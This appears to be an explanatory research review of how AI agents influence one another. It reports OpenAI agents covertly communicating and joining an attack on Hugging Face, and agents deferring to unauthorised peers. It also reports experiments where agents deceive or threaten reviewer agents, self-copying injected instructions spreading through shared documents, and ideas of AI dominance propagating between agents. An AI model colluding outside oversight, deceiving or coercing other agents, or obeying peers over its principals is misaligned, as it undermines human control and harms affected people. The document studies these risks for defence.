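A further version could test borrowed authority by giving the model the same sentence once as a quotation with its source and once as part of the orchestrator's own instructions. If the model follows the written rules, it should comply much more often in the second case. The difference would measure how much authority a sentence gains when an orchestrator issues it as an instruction instead of quoting it.

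### Did training teach agents to defer?

Written rules and practice during training both influence whom a model obeys. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with subagents through an official collaboration tool, but it intends its agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the unsanctioned communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. On this explanation, the models had learned that working with other agents is useful in settings where it was allowed, and then did the same where it wasn't.

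The evidence comes from old training runs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, investigators reviewed the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, and found rare cases in which agents had improvised a way to communicate although the official tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test the system, and another agent would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

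This is good evidence that side-channel communication became more serious during training, but much weaker evidence that the official collaboration tool caused it. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were already running an improvised message board in Artifactory, so it could have learned to use side channels by using them. OpenAI's account allows for both influences, with generalisation starting the behaviour and reinforcement strengthening it, but a search through past reasoning can't show how much each contributed.

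There is even less evidence about whether agents obey each other. An agent can read a peer's notes without doing what the peer wants. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along, and one agent that had doubts went ahead after a peer told it to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which had no authority over any of them.

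Anderson reports that OpenAI also blames subagent training for this deference. In the two accounts it published on August 26, OpenAI explains how the communication began but does not attribute the obedience to subagent training. Neither claim has been independently confirmed. Wijk and his colleagues had access to more than a thousand transcripts, but their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the accuracy of OpenAI's report.

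Other explanations fit the same events. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so a peer's instructions may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. Alternatively, training on hard tasks may have taught the models that enlisting help is a good general strategy, whether or not they ever practised as subagents. Anderson would find this more worrying, because a company can change how it trains subagents but would be reluctant to stop training models on hard tasks.

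The agents' surroundings also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation. The model's tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The test did not measure obedience to other agents, but it suggests that a habit acquired in training can depend heavily on what else is in the context.

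The most direct test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise with the collaboration tool, and to block every improvised communication channel. Researchers could then give both copies the same requests from users, orchestrators and unknown peers. If the copy without multi-agent practice deferred to unknown peers just as often, subagent training could not be the main cause. Researchers could also run a test that takes less compute, using saved versions of one model from different stages of training to check whether deference rose after multi-agent practice began, although other parts of the training would have changed over the same period.

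Anderson suggests comparing companies. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, so it would help to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way. The comparison could only be suggestive, because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI is already acting on its explanation. It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it plans to make agents more robust to messages from unverified channels. If this works, it will show that training can reduce deference, whatever caused it. The training will also have to teach models which agents to distrust and how to treat them. According to Anderson, after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training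 and partly to training specific to business tasks. When it trained Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared.

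## How well can one AI persuade, deceive or pressure another?

An agent can change what another agent does without authority over it. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, reviewer agents approved about 8% of flawed proposals when the submitting agent simply presented them. Approval rose to 27% when the researchers told the submitting agent to persuade the reviewer, 40% when they told it to deceive the reviewer and 14% when they told it to threaten the reviewer. The experiment also gave these agents more chances to win approval, which accounts for part of the rise.

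### Three kinds of influence

Persuasion, deception and coercion, the three kinds of influence from the Lisbon example, each change a different part of the target's decision. Persuasion changes what the target prefers, deception changes the facts it reasons from, and coercion changes the consequences of its options. Suppose an agent has written a billing program that occasionally gets an invoice wrong by a cent, and the agent needs a reviewer agent to approve the release.

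The author could persuade the reviewer by arguing that such a small error shouldn't block a release, or deceive it by claiming that an auditor has already approved the calculation, when no auditor has seen it. It could also coerce the reviewer by threatening to report it for delaying the project.

Persuasion, deception and coercion require different abilities. To deceive, an agent has to work out what the target can't check and then keep a false story consistent. To coerce, it needs something to threaten with. The study follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that coercion depends on the power to hurt, so an agent without that power can describe consequences but can't coerce.

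The researchers left out jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, because many other studies already cover it.

### Five settings

In each run, one agent (the influencer) tried to change the behaviour of another (the target). Three of the five settings were reviews, in which the target could approve or reject. In the other two, the agents were peers.

| Setting | What the influencer wants | Why the target should object | Turn limit |
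|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | Approval of a product feature | The feature breaks the company's privacy policy | 8 |
| Code review | Approval of a software release | The code has a security flaw or a rounding error | 8 |
| Methodology review | Approval of a scientific report | The report omits a planned analysis and denies doing so | 8 |
| Scheduling | A meeting at its principal's preferred hour | The target's principal is busy then | 12 |
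| Research | A switch to a topic the influencer favours | The target already has an assignment | 16 |

In the reviews and in scheduling, a turn is one message, so a limit of eight turns gave each agent four messages. In the research setting, a turn is a whole working session.

In the baseline runs of the reviews, the influencer had to present the proposal, stick to the documented facts and accept the decision. The persuasion prompt told it to win approval by persuasion without inventing anything. The deception prompt allowed it to make things up. The coercion prompt told it to use threats, and the software gave it tools to carry them out, for example by filing a report against the reviewer or a named employee. The research setting tested only persuasion.

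Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the influencer in the reviews and in scheduling. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B played the target. The researchers aimed for 100 runs of every pair of models in every scenario and condition, and got over 52,000 usable conversations. The research setting used different models, and for each pair the researchers planned 51 baseline runs, 102 in which the influencer had a hidden goal, and 102 in which it also had a list of tactics.

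### Results of the reviews

The table gives the increase in approval over the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviews, effect of the instruction | 18.9 | 31.2 | 5.7 |
| All three reviews, effect among attempts | 17.7 | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| Privacy review, effect of the instruction | 16.2 | 36.9 | −0.7 |
| Code review, effect of the instruction | 27.4 | 31.4 | 13.9 |
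| Methodology review, effect of the instruction | 10.4 | 13.6 | 8.6 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except that of coercion in the privacy review.

The effect of the instruction compares every run in which the influencer had the influence prompt with every baseline run:

effect of the instruction = approval rate with the prompt − approval rate at baseline.

The calculation also adjusts for differences between scenarios and between pairs of models. Because the researchers decided which runs got the prompt, the result is a fair estimate of the effect of giving an agent such a prompt. But it includes runs where the influencer refused. Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs, 69% of its deception runs and 13% of its persuasion runs. A low figure can therefore mean that a method works badly or that models refused to use it.

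The effect among attempts leaves out refusals. It compares only the runs in which the influencer tried the assigned method and followed the other rules with baseline runs in which it tried none of the methods. This better measures how well a threat works, but the comparison is less fair. The filter kept 91% of baseline runs and only 20% of coercion runs, and the runs it kept may differ from the rest in other ways, such as which models took part.

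The researchers also used a method that keeps every run, dividing the effect of the instruction by the rise in attempts it caused. The coercion prompt raised approval by 5.9 points across all runs and the share of runs with a threat by 61.6 points, so the estimated effect of a threat is 5.9 / 0.616, or about 9.5 points. The same calculation gives 20.4 points for persuasion and 41.7 for deception.

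Dividing in this way assumes that the prompt changed approval only through the attempts it caused, which isn't quite true because the prompt also came with extra turns. When the researchers adjusted for those turns, the estimates became about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion, and the estimate for persuasion stayed the same. The table's figure of 15 points for coercion is therefore probably too high.

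### More chances to say yes

A baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, whether approval or rejection. A run with an influence prompt ended early only if the reviewer approved the proposal. After a rejection, the influencer could try again until the eighth turn, so the reviewer had more chances to change its decision.

Most of the effect built up during those later turns:

| Increase in approval by | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
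|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's first reply | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Turn 4 | 9.3 | 15.9 | 3.2 |
| Turn 6 | 15.2 | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| Turn 8 | 19.1 | 31.3 | 5.8 |

The small effects at the first reply have two possible explanations. Influence may need several messages to work, or reviewers may sometimes give in to anyone who keeps asking. Separating these would require a baseline in which the influencer neutrally resubmits the same proposal after a rejection, which the study did not include.

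Still, extra turns are unlikely to explain most of the effect of deception. The coercion runs had the same extra turns, but their approval rate rose by only about 6 points. If extra turns alone had added 20 or 30 points, the coercion runs should have risen by as much, unless the threats and the many refusals cancelled the gain.

A company that deploys a reviewer agent should take the later figures seriously, whatever their cause. If its software lets an agent resubmit a rejected proposal without limit, repeated attempts are part of the risk.

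### Where lies mattered

The persuasion prompt banned fabrication, but 57% of the persuasion runs in the reviews contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The persuasion runs with false claims produced 62% of the approvals that persuasion won. The 18.9 points are therefore the effect of telling a model to persuade, and the model often responded partly by deceiving.

Honest persuasion seems to work too. Among attempts without false claims, the effect is almost as large, at 17.7 points. GPT-5.4 made false claims in only 13% of its persuasion runs and won approval in 31%, while Grok 4.20 made them in 81% and won approval in 15%.

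False claims helped much more in some reviews than in others. When the researchers told influencers to deceive in the privacy review, the reviewer approved 48% of the runs with a false claim and 16% of those without one. This is surprising because the reviewer already had the policy and the feature description in its context and could have checked the claims against them.

In code review the difference almost disappeared, with 48% approval with a false claim and 44% without one. The researchers read 30 of the approvals that involved no false claim and found that 24 relied at least partly on statements about how the company ran the software, which no document covered. The influencer had no way of knowing whether these statements were true, but the researchers counted a claim as false only if a document contradicted it. The figures for false claims therefore understate how much the influencers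 made up.

AI graders did this counting, and an audit found that 23% of their false-claim flags were wrong. The researchers then removed the common types of error. Human annotators later agreed with 85% of the false-claim findings they checked.

### Threats

Models that threatened more often did not win approval more often. In the reviews' coercion runs, Kimi K2.6 threatened 98% of the time and Opus 4.6 almost never, yet both won approval in 18% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in nearly every run and won approval in 13% and 12% of runs, respectively.

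When a reviewer rejected a proposal after a threat, it usually mentioned the coercion (80% of the time) and said it had no bearing on its assessment (77%). No approval message gave a threat as a reason. Nearly all approvals that followed a threat came at the first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case.

The arguments may have led to these approvals without the threats having any effect, or a reviewer may have given in to a threat and cited an argument because it sounded more respectable, as people and governments sometimes do. The messages don't show which happened, since a model's stated reason may not be what changed its decision. A better test would repeat the same arguments with and without a threat.

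The setup also let the influencer file reports against its own reviewer, an advantage few companies would give an agent. The researchers call this poorly designed oversight and don't consider it especially realistic where the stakes are high. They tested how well agents use such power once they have it, but didn't test whether agents could obtain it.

### Influence between peers

In the scheduling setting, each agent could see only its own principal's calendar. Each principal preferred an hour when the other was busy, and exactly one hour suited both. An influencer scored 1 for a meeting at its principal's preferred hour, 0.5 for another hour that suited its principal, and 0 for an unsuitable hour or no meeting.

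| Condition | Influencer's preferred hour | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuasion | 36% | 35% | 0.51 |
| Deception | 70% | 13% | 0.78 |
| Coercion | 54% | 45% | 0.54 |

When the influencer used persuasion, it got its preferred hour much more often than the baseline but gained nothing on average, because so many negotiations failed. Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to persuasion by offering the hour that suited them both, and the influencer usually turned it down.

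Some of this comes from instructions not to compromise. The persuasion and deception prompts both told the influencer to hold out for its preferred hour, and the coercion prompt banned concessions altogether. The difference between deception and persuasion is more informative because both prompts told the influencer to hold out. The coercion figures are harder to compare because a configuration error stopped those runs after 8 turns instead of 12, and every failed negotiation ended at that limit.

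The research setting is closer to the shared workspaces that real agents use. Two agents worked on methods for training a strong model with help from a weaker one. They shared a forum and file system but could not message each other directly. One agent, the influencer, had a hidden goal of drawing its peer away from the assigned topic, and could do this only through what it posted. An AI grader scored how far the peer's work had moved towards the influencer's topic, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a change of direction.

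Persuasion raised the rate of these changes by 21 percentage points on average, but the effect depended heavily on which model was persuading which. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate by 67 points when it targeted Sonnet 4.6, but by only 4 points when it targeted Grok 4.1 Fast, which is within the range of chance. GPT-5.4 had little effect on its peers' research, although it had done well at persuading reviewers.

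The influencers rarely fabricated anything here, unlike in the reviews. They could steer a peer by choosing which true results to post and how to present them. A fact-checking filter would miss this, and a rule against arguing for one's own research topic would also block ordinary scientific discussion.

### Do stronger models persuade or resist better?

According to *Inter-Agent Influence*, Breum and colleagues (2023) and Bozdag and colleagues (2025) both found that a model given a persuasive role could shift another model's stated position over several rounds of dialogue. Za and colleagues (2025) found that agents could persuade an AI monitor to approve actions it should have blocked.

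One difficulty is separating a strong persuader from a weak listener. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) has one model argue another out of a true fact, and defines the two abilities as

persuasion = share of attempts in which the listener adopts the false answer

resistance = 1 − persuasion.

When researchers test only one pair of models, they can't separate the persuader's skill from the listener's susceptibility. A success rate of 30% could mean a good persuader with a listener that is hard to persuade, or a poor persuader with one that is easy to persuade. To do that, researchers have to test each persuader on several listeners and each listener against several persuaders.

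*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could change each other's choices in moral dilemmas. The models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The two most easily persuaded, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their original choice in almost half of the scenarios. Persuasion mostly failed when the right choice was clear.

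*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested the persuader's strength more directly. Three models argued with 13 AI assistants in Brazilian Portuguese, over five turns, about topics such as taxes, religion and vaccines. The researchers first identified which topics an assistant had a position on and which it stayed neutral on.

| Persuader | Changed an existing position | Moved a neutral assistant |
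|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 81% |
| Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model | 59% | 77% |

The strongest persuader had a clear advantage when the assistant already held a position. When the assistant was neutral, all three persuaders did well, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the changes were probably noise, because the same conversation run twice ended in the same verdict only 79% of the time.

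Larger or stronger models weren't always harder to persuade. Opus 4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and the smaller Haiku 4.5 changed sides only 6% to 27% of the time against all three persuaders. Mistral Large 3, a large model, changed sides in 94% of its conversations with Opus 4.6. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that a model's training largely determines how easily it gives in.

Other evidence conflicts on whether larger models are harder to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. But in a test reported in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the larger of two Qwen 2.5 models was easier to persuade on medical questions than the smaller one.

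A model can be persuasive without being easy to persuade. In the 2026 experiment, Opus 4.6 was both the best persuader and one of the hardest models to persuade. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), by contrast, reported that the most persuasive models were also among the easiest to persuade.

Resistance also varies with the task. In the privacy review, telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to deceive raised approval by 85 points with Gemma 4 as the reviewer and by 83 with GPT-5.4 mini, but lowered it by 10 with Sonnet 4.6. In code review, however, GPT-5.4 raised Sonnet 4.6's approval rate by 62 points through deception. A reviewer that resists deception in one task could still be easy to deceive in another.

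### From a laboratory pair to a chain

These experiments measure what agents can do when told to influence another agent, but not how often they would try without being told. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) points out the same gap in research on how models persuade people. Refusal rates hint at willingness, but an agent that refuses an explicit request to deceive might still slightly distort the truth to finish a task. The researchers also did not control for the possibility that the models recognised a test and behaved differently because of it.

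Two details of the reviews may have made the reviewers easier to influence. The reviewers ran with reasoning off, while the influencers had it on. The software also delivered the influencer's messages to the reviewer as user messages, which models learn to treat as having a user's authority. Repeating the reviews with the reviewers' reasoning on, and with the messages delivered as tool results, would show how much either detail matters. The reviews included none of the newer models, such as Mythos 5.

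Every test stopped after one hop, from one agent to another, which is the largest gap for understanding delegation chains. A success rate for one pair can't simply be multiplied along a chain, because each later agent may be a different model with a different job and may receive a different version of the message.

A false claim can also become more credible as it passes between agents. In the code reviews, reviewers sometimes repeated an influencer's unsupported statement as fact when they approved a release. A third agent reading that approval would get the claim from a trusted reviewer who believed it.

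## How far does influence spread beyond the first agent?

A cascade is the spread of an instruction, belief or goal from agent to agent beyond its first recipient. Some cascades stop after one or two hops, and others reach nearly every agent in a system. How far a cascade spreads depends mostly on how many other agents each convinced agent reaches and how often those agents accept what they receive.

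### A simple model of spread

Suppose each convinced agent passes an idea to b agents that haven't met it before, and each of those accepts it with probability p. A convinced agent then convinces, on average,

R = b × p

other agents. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number.

With b = 5 and p = 0.1, R is 0.5. The first agent convinces 0.5 agents on average, and the next hop adds 0.25. The expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 2 agents. With p = 0.3, R is 1.5, and each hop adds more agents on average than the one before. By the fifth hop, the expected total is about 21 agents.

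| Expected new agents at hop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| R = 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 20.8 |

The turning point in this example is p = 0.2, where R is 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the same condition another way, saying that an idea tends to grow exponentially if each agent that adopts it meets more than 1/p others.

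These totals are averages, and chance matters a lot in the first few hops. Mathematicians call this model a branching process, which is certain to die out if R is 1 or less and may survive if R is higher. With R = 1.5, the cascade in the example dies out about 32% of the time, and in just over half of those cases the first agent convinces nobody. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) tested the threshold with agents that create further agents, each making eight attempts. None of the populations reached 100,000 agents when each agent created 0.9 others on average, but 21% did when the average was 1.1.

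*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold, so developers would have to estimate R separately for each system.

### Hearing the same claim from several peers

The simple model gives each agent one chance to accept a claim, but in a shared workspace an agent may see the same claim five times. If each message had an independent 10% chance of convincing the agent, at least one of the five would succeed about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The chances aren't independent, though, because an agent may find a claim more believable when several peers already accept it.

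In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked it to adopt or decline the claim. The probability of adoption followed an S-curve as endorsements increased, staying low at first and then rising steeply. A plausible claim needed three endorsements from experts to reach a 50% probability of adoption, but more than nine from unreliable peers.

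Thirty such agents then influenced one another. In a clustered network, where an agent's contacts also tend to be in contact with each other, an average of 67% of the agents ended up believing the claim. In a random network with the same number of links, 43% did. The simple model predicts the opposite, since messages in a cluster often go to agents that have already heard the claim, but here the repetition convinced them.

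Banerjee and Moghaddas kept adding agents that never gave up the claim, until the whole population believed it. When they withdrew that pressure, the population still believed the claim. The agents ran on small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and gave one-word answers, so the shape of the curve is more informative than the exact numbers.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that the same proportion of support can have very different effects depending on how many accounts an agent follows. Their agents, which also ran on a small model, decided whether to share political posts after learning how many of the accounts they followed had done so. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the rate ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on the post.

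Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time if it supported gun rights, and at most 23% of the time if it was one of three other posts. In a network of 1,000 agents with an average of two contacts each, the gun post jumped from 1.6% of agents at the start to about 73% at the end. The other posts had to start with a larger share of agents to spread as widely, and their final share rose smoothly with their starting share.

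Baumann and Starnini predicted these cascades well from the behaviour of single agents, as long as they measured that behaviour separately for each number of contacts. When they used one average response for every agent, the predictions failed, and for the gun post on that network they missed the large cascade entirely. A model therefore has no single value of p that a developer could measure once and reuse. The good predictions also depended on a very simple agent, which had no memory, answered yes or no, and was told to maximise engagement.

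### Copies of one model decide alike

The simple model also assumes that agents decide independently. Many agents in real systems are instances of the same model, and Anthropic found in August 2026 that such agents often make the same choice even when they have many options. Besides the 18 agents that picked the same name for a code branch, several agents in a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had given them a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

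This changes how far influence can go, although it isn't itself influence, because the agents weren't steering one another. In the extreme case, all copies react identically, so 10% of messages convince every copy and the rest convince none. The average p is still 0.1, and with b = 5 the formula still gives R = 0.5. But a message that convinces one copy convinces all of them, and by the fifth hop it reaches 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. The expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3,906, or about 392 agents, compared with 2 when the copies decide independently.

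Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and messages change as agents pass them on. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, partly because they won't all run on Claude. A low average acceptance rate still gives little protection if an attacker can try many messages on one copy and send out the one that works.

Agents can also reach a mistaken consensus without a persuader. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these favoured the right option when combined. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. When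 groups chose wrongly, the agents either never mentioned the decisive facts or gave them less weight than what everyone already believed.

### How much influence arrives second-hand?

An agent that changes its mind after reading ten posts may have heard from the original persuader each time, or from other agents already persuaded. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce tried to separate these two influences. They took five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts, kept only the pattern of who followed whom, and replaced each account with an agent. One agent argued for a policy statement, and in half the runs another argued against it. For ten rounds, the other agents read a feed and could post, comment, like or repost. The researchers ran the experiment twice with the opposing agent and twice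 without it for every combination of the five networks, 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), for a total of 4,400 runs.

After every round, each of the other agents answered a question about the statement with seven options, from full disagreement to full agreement. The researchers didn't just record the answer. They read off the probability pₖ that the model gave to each option k and calculated

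belief = Σ pₖ (k − 1) / 6,

which runs from 0 to 1 and can register a small shift that leaves the agent's chosen option unchanged.

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents on the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, compared with 22% to 52% on the densest network. The pattern reversed when an opponent was present, with 37% to 55% of agents on the sparser networks and 49% to 68% on the densest moving towards the agent arguing for the statement. More links therefore don't always mean more spread, but only one network was dense, so some other feature of it could explain the difference.

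With one persuader, the agents' average belief moved away from the view the model gave without any context, but with two competing persuaders it ended much closer to that view. Many individual agents were still unsettled. With GPT-4o, about 58% started out neutral and then swung back and forth.

The researchers counted how many of a persuader's posts reached each agent directly and how many came through another agent that had taken the persuader's side. They then estimated how much belief changed with each extra post of either kind. In the runs with two persuaders, direct posts added up over ten rounds to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the statement and 0.22 to 0.32 against it. Relayed posts against the statement added up to only 0.015 to 0.053, and relayed posts in favour had little or no measurable effect. Most of the measured influence was direct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, a relayed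 post against the statement was linked to about as much change as a direct one.

The runs with one persuader are harder to explain. Most agents moved towards the persuader, but the number of posts they had seen, direct or relayed, barely predicted how much they moved. The set-up may have caused part of the movement. Each agent's instructions described its current stance, and the software updated the instructions as the agent's belief changed, so a small early shift could have reinforced itself. All 4,400 runs included at least one persuader, so the results can't show how far beliefs would have drifted without one. The agents' messages do little to explain the shifts, since only 0.18% of them openly reversed a position.

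### Instructions that copy themselves

A relayed opinion loses influence if the agents in the middle have no reason to repeat it. An instruction can avoid this by including a request to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described early attacks of this kind, in which malicious prompts copied themselves across connected agents like a computer virus. At that stage, the concern was mainly about agents that exchange messages directly.

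*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that belonged to different people and never communicated directly. The assistants read and wrote ordinary documents at the request of their owners, who shared those documents with one another. The researchers planted an instruction in one document and followed it into an assistant's memory, then into the next document that assistant wrote.

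In three larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted documents each, the instruction reached 90% to 100% of assistants running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 60% to 80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. Assistants that picked it up early each passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, a direct measurement of R above 1. R later fell below 1 because few assistants remained that hadn't already picked it up.

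This average hides large differences between assistants. Of those that picked up the instruction, 53% passed it to nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. The biggest spreaders were those whose documents were read by the most assistants.

Documents also persist, which the simple model does not account for. In one simulation, a single document passed the instruction directly to 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those infections and the ones they led to made up 22 of the 30 in that run. Spread sometimes stalled for more than 20 steps and then resumed when someone opened an old file, so a cascade that appears to have died out may not be over.

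To help the attack spread, the researchers tuned the instruction separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the main experiments, assistants also sent their documents to an attacker-controlled server, which restored the instruction to its original wording. Without the server, the wording degraded at every hop. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 trial runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of attempts were reaching a second assistant. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that self-copying instructions also emerged during adversarial training of its own models, with no effect outside simulated tools.

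### Can a harmful idea spread by persuasion?

An agent may also pass an idea on because it has adopted it. To find ideas that spread this way, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model write candidates, tested them on agents, and had the model revise the most successful ones over several generations. Some were benign, such as concern for whales, and others were misaligned, such as the dominance of AI over humans or of one country over the rest.

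In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them held an idea from the start and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as convinced only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea when the experiment ended. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Gemini agents abandoned their coding work and wrote a program to copy the idea into other files.

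Most of this spread went directly from the first agent to the others. Adoption was low when the first agent could message only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest.

The other experiment tested longer chains. An agent holding the idea met a new agent, and each had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The software then erased the conversation, leaving only the files the agents had written. Each newly convinced agent went on to meet others. Several ideas lasted ten hops from one agent to the next, although their content often changed. With Haiku 4.5, however, no misaligned ideology spread.

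Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested ideas that told agents to do something, from advertising a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. The first agent succeeded in 61% of its meetings. A later agent's success depended on where it had stored the idea:

| Where the later agent kept the idea | Success per meeting | Meetings needed for growth (1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| In a file that the software adds to its standing instructions | 55% | About 2 |
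| In another file | 17% | About 6 |

Agents with the idea in another file usually failed because they never brought it up. This also happened when agents had coding tasks, because a convinced agent often focused on its project and forgot the idea.

The experiment measured p but not b, because the researchers arranged the meetings. A real agent might not meet even two suitable strangers before someone resets it, and its peers may be running models that don't accept the idea. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these ideas even when it was the first agent and the instructions were already in its own files. But more capable models weren't always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped the spread almost completely.

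Ideas spread less in conditions closer to real use. When the researchers built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method failed to produce an idea that spread through posts alone. They also searched the real Moltbook's posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 in which some 400 authors tried to start a cascade. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic. Some other agents followed the instructions in the posts, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did, so the idea had travelled one hop at most.

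### Spread through hidden associations

A preference can spread from one agent to another even if no agent mentions it. Language models have associations that make no sense to a reader. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when it is instructed to love the number 613. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried every three-digit number to find associations like this one, then tested whether they would pass along a chain of six agents.

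The researchers told the first agent to love a number and to share its enthusiasm. The first agent talked to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal. Talking about any number can change the answer, so they compared the results with those from conversations about random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the animal, averaged over the ten numbers with the strongest link to it.

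| Agent in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The effect weakened along the chain, but at the sixth agent it was still statistically significant for three of the ten animals tested.

The influence was much weaker for behaviour that matters more, such as answering truthfully. The researchers compared numbers linked to truthful answers with numbers linked to false ones in a chain of three agents. On a test of common misconceptions, the difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. An openly misaligned instruction lowered the same model's accuracy by about 15 points. The associations are also specific to a particular model, so an agent running a different one could repeat the number without picking up the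 preference.

### When did spread grow, and when did it stop?

The experiments define spread too differently for their percentages to be compared. For example, an agent that shares a post has done much less than one that rewrites its own instructions. The conditions under which influence spreads more widely are easier to compare.

| Experiment | Spread grew when | It weakened or stopped when | What was artificial |
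|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | Claims were plausible and contacts clustered | Claims were implausible | Small models, one-word answers |
| Baumann and Starnini | Enough agents shared the post at the start | Too few did | No memory, instructions to maximise engagement |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | One persuader had no opponent | Another agent argued back | No tasks, persuaders that never changed their minds |
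| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Many assistants read the same documents | Few unaffected assistants remained | Tuned attack, with a server repairing the wording |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Idle agents saved the idea in their standing instructions | Agents had tasks, a warning or a resistant model | Ideas selected for spreading, meetings arranged |
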